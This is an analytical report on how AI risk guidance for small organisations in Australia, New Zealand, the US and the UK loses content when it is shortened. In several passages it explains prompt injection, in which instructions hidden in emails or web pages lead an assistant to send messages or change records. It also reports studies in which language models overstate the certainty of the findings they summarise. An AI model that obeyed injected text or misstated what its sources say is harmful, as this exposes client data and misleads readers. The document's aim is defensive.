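| Separate processes for general-purpose and agentic AI | No practice | Partly, for general-purpose AI (4.2.3, 5.3.2) | Postponed (3.2) |
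| Incident analysis | Partly (1.2.6, 8.1.2) | Expanded (3.4) | Postponed (3.5) |
| Stress tests | 4.3.1 | Developers only (5.3.1) | Postponed (5.5) |
| Independent testing or audit | 4.5.1 | Kept (5.3.2, 5.3.3) | Postponed (5.6) |
| Fallback if the system fails | No practice | Added (6.2.4) | Postponed (6.4) |
| Risk tolerance | 2.1.1 | Merged (3.1.1) | Absent |
| Plan for residual risk | No practice | Added (3.3.3) | Absent |
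| Open-source components | 2.1.7 | Merged (3.1.2) | Absent |
| Copyright and Indigenous data rights | 3.1.5 | Merged (5.4.1) | Absent |
| Environmental responsibilities | 10.2.3 | Merged (3.2.3) | Absent |
| Harm to social structures | Introduction | Kept in introduction | Absent |

The short version is sometimes better than the long one. Its first task on impacts lists over-reliance among the examples, so a beginner sees a warning that a governance professional doesn't. It is also the only one of the three with an item on separate risk processes for agentic AI, meaning systems that carry out tasks as well as answer questions.

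Under "Next steps", a small firm should stress-test its safeguards by checking that they hold when someone deliberately tries to break them. The long version assigns a similar task to developers of general-purpose AI. A firm that follows the guidance in order could therefore do the test at the beginner's level, then find no equivalent task for deployers in the long version.

Some of the omitted subjects matter little to a small organisation. The Centre uses "harm to social structures" to mean effects such as misinformation that undermines elections or AI in education that widens the digital divide. A plumber can't do much about either, but a school might well contribute to the second, and would have no reason to think about that if it read only the short version. Few florists will install an open-source model themselves, though they may buy a product that contains one.

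Risk tolerance is harder to leave out. In the short version, a firm's first task on risk is to flag any use of AI that poses "unacceptable risk", but the guide has no item on deciding what is acceptable. The screening questions it offers instead may help to sort one use from another, but they can't settle whether the housing charity from the earlier examples should accept one wrong benefit deadline a month. Without an item on residual risk, the charity may never ask how many errors still get past the worker who checks the replies.

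The National AI Centre's short version covers privacy only in outline. It is not meant to replace an organisation's frameworks for data, privacy and cyber security, which the Centre says "should already be in place". This avoids duplication for a large company, but a four-person charity may have no such frameworks. None of the 30 items is a plain instruction not to paste client records into a public chatbot.

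Some of the short version's other gaps were already in the old standard. None of the three texts has a deployer practice that names prompt injection, though the long version includes "prompt manipulation" among the tests for developers of general-purpose AI. Multi-agent risks don't appear in any of the texts.

### Whether postponing a control means omitting it

More than half of the short version's items come under "Next steps", so the guide's value depends partly on whether readers reach them. The National AI Centre advises organisations to start with all six practices and add actions as their use of AI grows or their governance matures. The government's announcement, *New guidance helps Australian businesses adopt AI safely and responsibly*, presents the guidance as suitable both for businesses just starting out and for those managing more complex systems.

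There is a good case for postponing items, because readers can still see them, unlike risks that the guide leaves out. An owner who finishes the 13 starting items can see 17 more below them and has no reason to think the job is done. The order also helps someone with one free afternoon a month decide what to do first, which an unranked list of 30 or 63 tasks would not. If the longer list put the owner off altogether, they would not adopt even the first 13 controls.

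Some of the starting items depend on postponed ones. Item 5.3, under "Getting started", is to match monitoring to the risk levels found in the organisation's risk assessment, but that assessment is item 3.3, under "Next steps". Item 3.4, applying controls according to the level of risk, comes later still. An organisation that stops after 13 items will have screened its systems and flagged the dangerous ones without reaching the item on making them safer. It must also have someone oversee each system from the start, but it can postpone training that person to recognise the system's failures.

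The starting items do provide partial substitutes. A firm assesses the effects on people in item 2.1, tests the system in 5.2 and sets up ways to pause or override it in 6.2. These may be enough for an assistant that drafts advertisements, but the housing charity needs two more controls. The worker who checks replies should know from the first day that the assistant can invent a date, and the charity needs a way to answer urgent messages if the system goes down. Both controls are under "Next steps", although neither would take long to set up.

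Growth in AI use is also a poor signal for when to move to the second list. The charity could use one assistant for the same task for five years, with hardly any growth, and a mistake could still harm a client in any of those years. The short version has no deadline for starting the second list. If, to use an invented figure, a quarter of the organisations still on the first list moved to the second each year, 56% would still be on the first after two years, without the protection of the postponed controls.

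A better signal would be a change in what the system does. For example, a firm might have to finish the risk assessment and train the overseer before letting an AI system influence a decision about a person. The firm could leave the stress test until the system can read messages from strangers or act by itself. This would keep the first list short for the advertising assistant and give the charity the controls it needs sooner.

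### The 2026 web versions

The government moved part of the way towards such a rule when it put the guidance on a new website. Digital Watch's *Australia launches national AI platform ‘AI.gov.au’* describes the site as a source of help for smaller businesses and not-for-profits. The downloadable documents have barely changed and are still dated October 2025. The National AI Centre kept the short version's 13 starting items and 17 next steps.

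The web pages differ more. In 2025 the National AI Centre distinguished the audiences mainly by size, expertise and experience with AI. On its new site, it recommends the short version for teams that are new to AI or use it in low-risk ways, and the long version for organisations with high-risk uses. This is an improvement, because a two-person recruitment agency that uses AI to rank applicants can do more harm than a large company that uses it to tidy up meeting notes.

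But it is awkward for small organisations with high-risk uses. The National AI Centre's *Know the risks* page lists situations that need stronger controls, including the use of personal or confidential information and systems that influence important decisions about people. The housing charity's assistant handles personal information in nearly every message. If the charity follows the advice to use the long version, it will face 63 practices written for governance professionals and technical experts, and it has neither. The site has no version for non-specialists with one risky system, although many schools, clinics and charities probably fit that description.

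The National AI Centre's web page for the long version of *Guidance for AI adoption* also leaves out the introduction on harms to people, communities and social structures, the questions about which features make a system riskier, and the crosswalk, all of which remain in the downloadable document. The page adds links to official advice on cyber security and privacy, and an instruction to keep clear records of governance decisions, testing, incidents and monitoring. That instruction restores some of what the crosswalk's two missing references had hidden. The material on existing law now has its own page, the Centre's *AI and Australian law*, where a small business is more likely to find it than in the middle of a 53-page document.

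These changes make it harder to say what "the guidance" contains. Harm to social structures appears in the downloadable document but not on the web page, so a researcher comparing two guides needs to record the format as well as the title and date.

### Removing risks for political reasons

Australia shortened its guidance mainly because readers had asked for something easier to use. In the United States, the White House's America's AI Action Plan, from July 2025, instructs NIST to revise the AI Risk Management Framework and remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. The administration gave a different kind of reason for these changes, presenting them as a way to protect free speech and keep ideological bias out of AI. NIST is still working on the revision, so the 2023 text remains current.

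How much protection the framework would lose depends on how NIST carries out the instruction. The 2023 text treats a diverse team as a safeguard, on the grounds that people with different backgrounds and expertise will notice different problems. Deleting that passage would remove the safeguard. Harmful bias is not on the White House's list, so NIST could keep its material on unfair results for particular groups. It could also keep the framework's assessment of the environmental impact of AI models while removing any reference to climate change. The generative AI profile is a separate document with its own entries on information integrity and environmental impacts, and NIST would have to decide whether to revise that too.

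Supporters of the change can fairly reply that every list of risks reflects someone's values. People disagree about what counts as misinformation, and a government that tells companies to control it may discourage lawful speech. But this argument is about what government guidance should try to prevent, and it doesn't show that false content is rare or harmless. A business that publishes an AI-generated falsehood about a competitor has the same problem regardless of the term NIST uses.

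The Australian choices weren't purely technical either. The Centre explained why it wanted shorter guidance, but not why it cut particular items. It said it had removed redundant language, but that doesn't describe the warning about over-reliance. The old standard had two practices on environmental responsibilities. The long version reduced them to part of a reference to "ESG" (environmental, social and governance commitments), and the short version left them out. A reader can't tell whether the Centre thought the subject unimportant for small firms or ran out of room.

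Readers can recover a missing subject more easily when it has been cut only from a summary than when it has been cut from the source. An Australian business that wants to know about open-source components can look them up in the longer version. If NIST removes a subject from the framework, a reader who follows a short guide back to its source won't find it there, and anyone who later writes a checklist from the new text will leave it out without having decided to.

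The effect could spread beyond the United States. Australia's National AI Centre drew on NIST's framework and its generative AI profile for the long version of its guidance, and it expects future versions to reflect international changes. The Centre also drew on ISO/IEC 42001 and Australia's AI ethics principles, so it has other grounds for keeping a subject that NIST drops. But it would have to notice the deletion and decide to keep the subject. The crosswalk it has published so far would not help, because it compares the guidance only with Australia's earlier standard.

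## Shortening the wording: definitions, conditions and uncertainty

When a writer shortens a guide, it can still mention a risk but lose most of the advice about it. The Australian and New Zealand guide for small businesses illustrates this because it gives the same advice at three lengths: a main text, a nine-item checklist and a summary of four "key actions". The key actions are missing from the Australian Cyber Security Centre's January 2026 PDF but appear at the top of the current web version, on the site of the Centre's parent agency, the Australian Signals Directorate.

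### One guide at three lengths

The main text has 13 measures for reducing three risks, and a short example about chatbots. The table compares how the three versions cover the main subjects.

| Subject | Main text | Key actions | Checklist |
|---|---|---|---|
| What staff may share | Set a policy that defines what they can't upload | Set policies | Owner knows what is safe to share |
| Personal details | Remove or change them | Absent | Absent |
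| Supplier's use of data | Review policies and terms | Review practices | Three items: collection and storage, ownership, training of models |
| Output | Check for inaccurate, biased, unethical or irrelevant content | Verify it | Owner knows how to fact-check it |
| Human involvement | In decisions, especially high-stakes or sensitive ones | In important business decisions | Absent |
| Prompt injection | Explained | Absent | Absent |
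| Unusual behaviour by the system | Monitor for it | Absent | Absent |
| Processes that use AI | Review them regularly | Absent | Absent |
| Staff training | Train and remind | Train | Owner has provided it |
| Supplier's security | Evaluate reputation and commitment | Review practices | Owner has verified commitment |
| Incidents | Understand the supplier's process | Absent | Owner knows the process |

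Four of the 13 measures have no counterpart on the checklist, even a loose one: removing personal details, involving a human in decisions, monitoring for anomalies and reviewing processes that use AI. The checklist also omits prompt injection. Its first item, about understanding the benefits and risks of AI, could cover all of these, but only for an owner who already knows about them. The main text has five measures against data leaks and five against unreliable or manipulated output, while the checklist has four items about data and only one about output.

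A café owner loses little when the checklist leaves out monitoring, because the main text never explains what an unusual pattern in an AI system would look like. Leaving out human involvement is a bigger loss, because it is one of the agency's four key actions and needs no technical knowledge. Someone who reads only the top of the web page will learn about human involvement but not about incidents, which the checklist does cover.

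The measures that remain also change. In the main text, a human should take part in decisions "especially" when the stakes are high or the work is sensitive. The key actions list human oversight for important business decisions. A reply about one client's benefit deadline is high-stakes for the client, but few managers would call it an important business decision. The chatbot example is stricter than either, since it requires a qualified person to review answers on legal, medical or financial matters before anyone acts on them.

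The main text lists four faults that staff should check for in output, including biased language, but the checklist mentions only fact-checking. An owner who only fact-checks a job advertisement could miss wording that puts off older applicants, even if every statement is true. The main text also explains that a supplier's use of customer data for training may depend on the settings or the type of subscription, but the checklist item is only to confirm whether it happens. An owner might check this for the firm's paid account while an employee pastes the same data into a free one.

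Even small edits can remove useful information. The January checklist gives ISO 27001, an information security standard, and NIST's AI framework as examples of what to look for in a supplier. The web checklist mentions only a "recognised" framework. Both names are still in the web version's glossary, but they appear nowhere else on the page.

In the joint guide, the owner should evaluate the supplier's commitment to security. Own Your Online has a similar measure, but there the owner should "ensure" that the AI tool has such a commitment. An owner can complete an evaluation even if the result is bad, but few small firms could ensure a good one. The new wording also attributes the commitment to the tool, although only the supplier can make one.

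### How the definition of prompt injection narrows

In prompt injection, an attacker puts instructions in text that an AI system reads. The attacker may type them into a chatbot, or place them in an email, file or web page that the system reads while doing a task for someone else. The second method is possible because a language model receives both the user's request and the document as text, and can't always separate the instructions it should follow from the rest of the text.

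The Australian Signals Directorate's glossary defines prompt injection as "Malicious instructions embedded in user inputs to manipulate AI into producing harmful outputs." Its example is a hacker who tricks a chatbot into revealing confidential data. Most readers would take "user inputs" to mean what somebody types, which leaves out malicious instructions that reach the AI in other ways. The main text has a slightly broader definition, "malicious inputs disguised as legitimate requests", and doesn't specify where the inputs come from.

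The difference affects what a reader does next. Suppose only four employees can use the housing charity's AI assistant, but it reads emails from strangers all day, and any of those emails could contain instructions. The manager could reasonably but wrongly conclude from the glossary that no hacker can reach the assistant.

The definition also describes the result of an attack too narrowly. "Harmful outputs" suggests a bad answer, which a worker might notice. But if an assistant can send messages or change records, an attack might make it do so before anyone reads its output. A manager with the broader definition would ask what the assistant reads and what it can do without approval. None of the guide's five measures against unreliable or manipulated output limits what the system can do, although human involvement in decisions would help.

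The glossary is nearly adequate for an attack on a customer chatbot, which is the guide's own worked example. Many small firms use AI only through a chat window, but they are still exposed to the second route when an employee asks a chatbot to summarise a web page. A document that an employee uploads might count as a user input on a generous reading, but few employees would think of a web page as their own input.

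This loss had little to do with space, since replacing "user inputs" with "text the AI reads, including emails and web pages" would add only seven words. Own Your Online's page is much shorter than the joint guide but has the better definition in this case, because it has no glossary and uses the broader wording of the guide's main text.

### Four losses in one sentence

Shortening a sentence can remove a condition, an exception, a degree of certainty or a reason, or all four at once. In the invented example below, a data protection adviser writes the first version for the housing charity, and an editor then trims it to fit on a poster.

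| What the editor has just cut | What remains |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Case notes are probably safe to paste into the assistant if staff remove the names, except notes about children, because the supplier may keep the text. |
| The reason | Case notes are probably safe to paste into the assistant if staff remove the names, except notes about children. |
| The degree of certainty | Case notes are safe to paste into the assistant if staff remove the names, except notes about children. |
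| The exception | Case notes are safe to paste into the assistant if staff remove the names. |
| The condition | Case notes are safe to paste into the assistant. |

The sentence has shrunk from 26 words to nine, and it now permits what the adviser was trying to prevent.

Staff who don't know the reason for the rule can't extend it to cases it doesn't mention. Someone who knows that the supplier may keep the text will hesitate before uploading a scanned letter with a client's address on it, but someone who knows only the rule about names in case notes may not. Computer security has a long history of rules passed on without their reasons.

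"Probably" was a warning that removing names might not be enough, though it can look like padding. Without it, readers have no reason to check further. In a small town, a note about a tenant with triplets and a guide dog identifies the tenant even without a name. The joint guide's main text has a better test, which is whether anyone could still use the details to identify a person or link the details to one.

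The exception protected the clients whom a leak could hurt most. A writer who wants a rule for the typical case will tend to cut it first because it applies to few cases. Removing the condition does the most damage, since it turns a limited permission into a general one.

An editor with no room for conditions can still choose whether the rule is too strict or too lenient. "Don't paste case notes into the assistant" is only seven words long and is safe in every case. But the charity gives up a useful service, and staff who think the ban unreasonable may ignore it. If they do follow it, the overly strict rule wastes some of their time but doesn't expose a client.

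### What language models change when they summarise

Someone cutting 50 pages to one can now ask a language model for a draft. The experiments closest to this task use scientific and medical texts, whose authors tend to qualify their claims carefully.

Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original abstracts and articles. They looked for three changes: findings about a particular group becoming claims about a whole category, past-tense results moving into the present tense, and descriptions becoming recommendations. One original conclusion was that weekly treatment with a diabetes drug, at either of two doses, controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. One model's summary called the drug an effective and safe treatment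 option for them. It left out the doses, the duration and the comparison with a placebo, and added the claim about safety.

Of 100 medical abstracts, 20 had a broad conclusion of one of these kinds. The number rose to 46 in DeepSeek's summaries of the same abstracts, and to 87 when the researchers told DeepSeek not to introduce any inaccuracies. For DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3 70B, the increase over the originals ranged from 26 to 73 percentage points, depending on the model and the prompt. Summaries by Anthropic's Claude models did not differ significantly from the originals, and the instruction about accuracy slightly improved those of Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

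Peters and Chin-Yee also compared the models' summaries with summaries that experts had written for doctors, covering 100 medical articles. The odds of a broad conclusion were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries. But these experts may be more careful than most people who write for the public, so the gap between the models and an ordinary communications team could be smaller.

The percentages don't apply directly to risk guidance. Peters and Chin-Yee tested the newest models in their study in March 2025, and developers have since replaced them. The researchers also counted recommendations and the present tense as signs of overgeneralising, and these make up most of a checklist. They did not judge whether the broader claims were true. Someone shortening a guide should worry mainly about losing stated limits, such as the 26 weeks.

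*From 'May' to 'Is'* (Belem, Wu and colleagues, 2026) looks only at certainty. Models rewrote single sentences from research papers and radiology reports, and another model judged whether each new version was more or less certain than the original. Up to 75% of sentences changed in certainty when models rewrote scientific findings as news. The five main models changed the certainty of between 12.5% and 26.8% of sentences when simplifying radiology findings for patients, a task closer to writing a guide for beginners. Most of the models raised certainty more often than they lowered it.

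In the medical texts, Claude Haiku 4.5 raised the certainty of 20% of sentences after one paraphrase and 40% after five. This matters for guidance that is rewritten from a framework into a profile, then a guide and a checklist. In news rewriting, explicit instructions to preserve meaning and certainty, and to add nothing unsupported, lowered the average rate of change from 64% to 42%. They also made increases and decreases in certainty roughly equal.

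Human writers do this too. By the same measure, 24% of the human-written news versions differed in certainty from the original findings, though Belem and colleagues warn that this is not a controlled comparison. Their measure is also fairly rough, because the people who helped validate it often disagreed about which of two sentences was more certain. In whole radiology reports, the models changed only 2% to 5% of the sentences.

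Source papers may already have lost some of their caution before anyone summarises them. *SciZoom* (2026) found that hedging words such as "may" and "suggest" became 22.8% less frequent in machine-learning abstracts after language models came into use, while assertive words such as "demonstrate" held steady. This is consistent with researchers using models to write, but it doesn't prove that the models caused the change.

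Readers can then widen a claim further. In *Generics in science communication*, Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026) showed 432 people research conclusions in different wordings, including unqualified ones such as "statins reduce the risk" of heart problems. Lay readers interpreted the unqualified claims more broadly than psychologists and biomedical researchers did, by about a third to half a point on a five-point scale. A specialist may therefore approve a short sentence because they supply the missing limits, without noticing that a non-specialist won't.

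The same experiment gives a reason to cut some hedges. Participants found conclusions with "might" or "the study suggests" slightly less credible than unqualified ones. When asked directly how to report a result, 64% chose "this study suggests", while many criticised "might" as too vague to be useful. So writers who keep the uncertainty should try to be specific about it. If someone has counted the errors, "the assistant gets about one date in 50 wrong" is more useful than "the assistant might make mistakes".

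### Better summaries, and what their readers can't see

Language models can describe the limitations of evidence better than people do. In *ChatGPT‐4o Compared With Human Researchers in Writing Plain‐Language Summaries for Cochrane Reviews*, Ágústsdóttir, Rosenberg and Baker (2025) had assessors judge summaries of 18 Cochrane reviews, which pool the evidence on medical treatments, without knowing who or what had written each summary. ChatGPT-4o described the limitations of the evidence adequately in 64% of assessments, compared with 36% for the published human summaries.

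The prompt probably explains much of this. The researchers based it on Cochrane's own instructions and revised it after early versions led the model to invent, omit or alter content. The two people who assessed the limitations also belonged to a Cochrane editorial group and co-authored the study. Even so, the result suggests that a model with a detailed list of what to keep can omit less than a busy expert. For a risk guide, the list might require every condition, exception and estimate of certainty in the source.

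To preserve uncertainty in plain language, Cochrane also suggests standard phrases for different levels of evidence, as *Classification of Cochrane Plain Language Summaries by Conclusiveness* (2026) explains. If there is strong evidence of a large effect, the writer can state that the treatment causes a large reduction. If the certainty is very low, the suggested wording is that it is "unclear" whether the treatment has an effect. A guide to AI could do the same for its controls by adding only a few words per item.

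Asking readers whether they understand a summary won't reveal what it lacks. In *A Human-in-the-Loop Corpus for LLM-Based Simplification of Scientific Summaries* (2026), readers with scientific backgrounds preferred a model's simplified version for understanding in 73 of 92 judgments. The researchers still had experts edit the simplified texts, because the easier wording sometimes lost some of the scientific meaning.

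*ReLay* (Chan, Han and colleagues, 2026) measured comprehension as well as preference. Fifty lay readers understood health research better after questioning a chatbot and reading a summary tailored to their questions than after reading an expert's summary. The questioning may have helped as much as the summary, and practice may also have contributed, because everyone read the experts' versions first. Personalising summaries could also increase the risk of invented content and of reinforcing readers' biases.

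An automatic check may be designed to ignore omissions. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) reproduces the instructions for a working system that checks AI-written clinical notes against consultation transcripts. The instructions state that information missing from the note is not an error. That may be sensible for a note, which has to leave out most of a conversation. But if a council used a similar checker on its one-page AI guide, the guide could pass without mentioning human oversight, as long as it contained no false statements. To catch that omission, the checker would need a list of points the guide must include.

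### What people pass on to each other

Guidance can keep getting shorter after publication, as when an owner tells a manager about it and the manager tells a new employee. Moussaïd, Brighton and Gaissmaier (2015), in *The amplification of risk in experimental diffusion chains*, studied this kind of retelling in 15 chains of up to ten people. The first person in each chain spent 18 minutes reading six media articles about triclosan, an antibacterial chemical with disputed risks, then discussed the chemical with the second person, who discussed it with the third, and so on.

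The researchers divided the conversations into units of information, such as a particular side effect in mice. In the chain they describe in detail, the first person mentioned 30 units. Thirteen reached the next stage and three reached the end, all of them distorted. People along the way added seven units, two of which survived. The chains also drifted apart, with one ending up focused on breastfeeding and another on environmental damage.

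The sense of danger lasted better than the facts. Negative statements survived more often than positive ones, and people tended to shift the message towards their own opinion of the risk. If the same happens with AI guidance, a new employee may learn that the boss is worried about chatbots without learning which client details to keep out of them.

A writer with the source open should do much better than someone recalling a conversation. Moussaïd and colleagues studied a single chemical, and nobody in their chains had written instructions to pass on, so their results are weak evidence of how an agency edits a document. They are more relevant to a small firm where only one person has read the guide, and they are a good reason to give every employee the same written page, however short.

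### Reading the checklist with its main text

The agencies could reply that a checklist is meant to remind people of a text they have read, and that much of this criticism overlooks that purpose. NCSC-NZ describes the nine-item list as a way for owners to make sure they understand the main risks and steps. On this view, "I know where and how to fact-check" is a reasonable item, because the explanation is a few pages earlier and repeating every condition would reproduce the guide.

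The reply works only if the owner has read the main text. The joint guide's layout encourages this by putting the checklist after the explanations in both the PDF and the web version. Own Your Online's four-item list is a separate one-page download with no link back to the explanations, so an owner who forwards it to a manager sends none of the explanation.

The main text must also contain what the checklist leaves out. The joint guide's main text covers human involvement and the removal of personal details, which its checklist omits. Own Your Online's page and list both omit these points, as well as any rule on what staff may share with an AI tool. Someone could read both and still paste a client's medical history into a chatbot.

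The items also have to remind readers of the right things. The one on fact-checking might well remind an owner of the lawyer who filed invented cases, but none of the nine seems likely to remind anyone that an email can contain instructions for their assistant. An owner who did go back to look up prompt injection would find only the narrow definition in the glossary.

*Bad News Has Wings* (Jagiello and Hills, 2018) reports an experiment that gives some idea of how much going back to the source helps. In 14 chains, people passed on written messages about nuclear energy or food additives. At the sixth position, each chain split in two. One person saw only the previous message, while the other also read the original articles. Those who read the originals distorted 20% of the statements they passed on, compared with 61% for those who didn't. But both groups dropped statements at a similar rate,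 and the messages from those who read the originals were not significantly less negative. With only 14 chains, the experiment could have missed a modest effect.

This partly supports the agencies' reply, since people became more accurate when they returned to the text. It also suggests that they may return too late to change the impression the short message gave them. After reading a checklist weighted towards data and suppliers, an owner may think AI safety is mainly about those and skim the paragraph on manipulated output.

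The agencies could test their reply at little cost by asking owners who have ticked all nine items which decisions they would never leave to an AI system, and what might happen if a customer's email contained instructions for the system. If most gave sensible answers, the list would be working as a reminder. If not, two more items might help: "I know which decisions a person must make or check" and "I know what the AI tool reads and what it can do without my approval". The checklist would then have eleven items and would still fit on one page.

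## Turning judgement into questions and scores

Someone filling in a checklist can tick an item or leave it blank, but can't answer "partly" or "we don't know". A questionnaire can offer several answers, skip questions that don't apply and combine the results into a rating. Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) drafted one for AI in 2024, consulted the public on it and then decided not to publish it.

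### The British questionnaire

DSIT designed *AI Management Essentials* (2024) for any organisation that develops or uses AI, but mainly for small firms and start-ups. Officials looked for common themes in ISO/IEC 42001, NIST's AI framework and the EU's AI Act, and turned them into questions. They tested a prototype in three industry pilots and three workshops, and opened a public consultation on 6 November 2024.

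The draft has 54 questions in ten sections, on topics such as AI policy, fairness, risk assessment and reporting problems. More than half of the questions allow only a yes or no answer.

| Answers on offer | Number of questions | Example of a subject |
|---|---|---|
| Yes; no | 29 | Whether all employees can read the AI policy |
| For all systems; for some; not for any | 19 | Whether the organisation assesses its systems' risks |
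| Twice a year or more; once a year; less often | 3 | How often it reviews the AI policy |
| Always; sometimes; no | 2 | Whether it gets documents from suppliers |
| All; the majority; some | 1 | How many of its AI systems are on its register |

Some answers let the user skip later questions. This shortens the form, but it can also excuse the organisations that most need a question. One that has no definition of fairness for its systems leaves the fairness section at once, before the question about detecting unfair results. (By mistake, the draft also sends anyone who does assess risks from question 5.1 back to question 5.1.)

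DSIT planned to calculate a rating for each section and to generate recommended actions, but left both out of the draft. A fair formula would have been hard to write because some firms skip questions that others must answer. Suppose a full yes earns one point, "some" earns half a point, and the rating ignores skipped questions. In the section on bias, a firm with no records of its systems' training data earns no point for records and skips the question on checking that data for bias. If it answers yes to the other two questions, it scores 2 out of 3, or 67%. A firm with some records earns half a point for them but has to answer the question on checks. If it does no checks and answers yes to the other two questions, it scores 2.5 out of 4, or 63%, so the firm with better records gets the lower rating. Counting skipped questions as zero would fix that, but a firm that develops no AI would then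 score zero on four questions about development data.

### What the respondents said

DSIT received 65 responses, which it summarised in *Guidance for using the AI Management Essentials tool* (2026). Most respondents liked the tool's aims and structure, though DSIT gives no figures, only phrases such as "vast majority". Respondents had most trouble with technical terms and subjective questions. They also thought some questions implied more governance than a small firm needs, and pointed out that buyers of ready-made systems often lack the information they need from suppliers.

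ICAEW's *AI Management Essentials (AIME) Consultation* (2025), a response from a professional body for accountants, reports that small firms that tried the draft questionnaire found fairness, bias and impact assessment particularly difficult. One draft question is whether the organisation has clear definitions of fairness for systems that directly affect individuals. This category includes systems that process personal identifiers, according to DSIT's notes, so a firm might have to define fairness for software that reads names off invoices.

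Another question begins "Where appropriate" but offers only yes and no, so an organisation that thinks an impact assessment would be inappropriate has no suitable answer. ICAEW recommended adding "N/A", and an "I don't know" option leading to an explanation and a suggestion of whom to consult. In the response from BCS (2025), the professional body for IT, one member suggested "In progress". Without these options, a "no" could come from a charity that has never thought about the subject or from one that is halfway through the work, and the two charities need different advice.

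Respondents also wanted a more structured approach to monitoring systems after deployment. The draft covers monitoring for errors and unfairness, but it leaves the organisation to work out what to check. None of the 54 questions is about staff skills or training, although Adrian Hopgood of BCS noted that the sections on data and bias assume that decision-makers understand how AI works. Responsible AI UK (2025), a network of researchers, wanted questions on accountability and residual risk.

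The researchers didn't consider the tool overly burdensome. But the small firms that ICAEW heard from thought completing it properly would be difficult and unrealistic, and some said it could put businesses off using AI. The firms' view of the burden should probably count for more, because they had tried to fill the tool in.

In February 2026 DSIT announced that it would not publish the tool because it had concluded that the scope was too broad. It planned new guidance on basic governance for small and medium-sized firms that deploy AI, but gave no publication date. The guidance would use plainer language and might include templates, case studies and separate paths for different users. DSIT also dropped the idea of requiring the government's AI suppliers to complete the questionnaire. The requirement would have given suppliers a reason to improve their processes, but also to answer yes even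 when it was untrue, since the draft required no evidence.

Withholding the tool also had a drawback. A couple of the firms ICAEW heard from first thought of having an AI policy when they read the question about it. A firm with no other guidance might have benefited from a few prompts like that, even if it gave up on the section about bias.

### Having a process and having a safe system

One of the draft's questions is "Do you monitor all your AI systems for general errors and failures?" At the housing charity from the earlier examples, a worker checks every benefit deadline in the assistant's replies. At a two-person recruitment agency that uses AI to rank applicants, one partner checks each morning that the software is running. Both organisations can honestly answer yes. But the agency would notice only a crash, so the software could rank older applicants last for years without either partner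 realising.

Responsible AI UK listed this question as vague because it's unclear whether DSIT expects a log of failures or a formal evaluation. Clearer wording would distinguish between these two organisations, but it wouldn't show whether either system is safe, because the question is about process and safety depends on what happens to people afterwards. The charity has a good process and still sends out one wrong deadline a month. A florist who uses AI only to name bouquets harms nobody, even without a process.

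The section on impact assessment has the same problem. Responsible AI UK objected that it mostly covers whether a company has carried out an assessment, not what the impacts are. ICAEW warned that a firm could get a "false sense of assurance" from its own positive answers. For instance, it might collect documents from every supplier without asking for the right ones.

DSIT had good reasons to focus on processes, since an owner usually knows whether a process exists and the same question can work for a school and a plumber. If asked "Is your system safe?", an owner could only guess. A better compromise might be to ask for a recent result, such as "What was the last error you found, and what did you change?" The charity could answer that easily, while the agency would have to write "none" and might then wonder whether anyone had looked for errors. Such answers are harder to turn into a rating,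 but Alan Brown of BCS thought the real value of the exercise was the thinking behind the yes or no.

### What a risk matrix loses

The draft also has questions on whether an organisation's risk assessments give comparable results, and whether it checks them against its risk thresholds. A small firm would need some way to rate risks to answer yes, and many organisations use a risk matrix, a table with categories of likelihood on one side and severity on the other. Someone places each risk in a cell, and each cell has a rating, often shown as a colour.

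The categories form an ordinal scale, which ranks things without measuring the distance between them. As Krisper (2021) explains in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales*, adding or multiplying such ranks has no defined meaning, but people number the categories and do it anyway. *The Trouble With Risk Matrices* (Wall, 2011) gives a US Army example in which each score equals 0.4 times the likelihood rank plus 0.6 times the severity rank. A catastrophe that almost never happens and a marginal loss that is highly likely both score 2.8. The scores match because of the weights someone chose, and Wall found no explanation for those weights.

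*What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (Cox, 2008) showed that typical risk matrices can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, in some cases less than 10%. A matrix can give very different risks the same rating, and can rate the smaller of two risks higher.

Cox also set out conditions for avoiding the worst errors, which the blog post *Cox's risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (Eight to Late, 2009) explains in plain terms. Every risk rated high must be larger than every risk rated low. A small increase in likelihood and severity must not move a risk straight from low to high. And, as far as the grid allows, equal risks must not get different ratings at the two extremes. Only one pattern of three ratings on a three-by-three matrix can meet all these conditions. This invented matrix for the housing charity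 uses it:

| Chance in a year | Loss up to £10,000 | £10,000 to £20,000 | £20,000 to £30,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than two thirds | Low | Medium | High |
| One third to two thirds | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Less than one third | Low | Low | Low |

Four risks, also with invented figures, show what can still go wrong.

| Risk | Chance | Loss | Expected loss (chance × loss) | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
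| Assistant gives a visitor the wrong opening hours | 5% | £200 | £10 | Low |
| Staff paste client data into a public chatbot | 30% | £9,000 | £2,700 | Low |
| Charity compensates clients for wrong deadlines | 35% | £11,000 | £3,850 | Medium |
| Prompt injection exposes the client files | 30% | £29,000 | £8,700 | Low |

The opening hours and the pasted data are in the same cell, although one expected loss is 270 times the other. The wrong deadlines outrank the prompt injection, although their expected loss is less than half as large. Moving the boundaries would only change which risks are in the wrong order, because risks with the same expected loss lie on a curve and the cells have straight edges. On this matrix, the curve for £5,000 starts in a low cell, passes through a medium one and ends in another low one.

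Krisper retells Cox's example of a risk matrix from a US military standard. The matrix gives a medium rating to a leak of one ounce of fuel five times an hour, which adds up to 52.5 pounds a week, but a high rating to a single leak of ten pounds a week. Someone filling in a matrix could similarly underrate a small mistake that an AI assistant makes hundreds of times, if they think only about how bad each mistake is.

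A matrix can even do worse than chance when severe events are rare and mild ones are common. Suppose likelihood and severity each run from 0 to 1 and always add up to 0.9, and a two-by-two matrix divides both at 0.5. A risk with a likelihood and severity of 0.45 has an expected loss of about 0.20 and is rated low. A risk with a likelihood of 0.1 and a severity of 0.8 has an expected loss of only 0.08 but is rated medium. With these numbers, an organisation that followed the ratings would always deal with the smaller risk first, while choosing at random would get the order right half the time.

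### Defences and repairs

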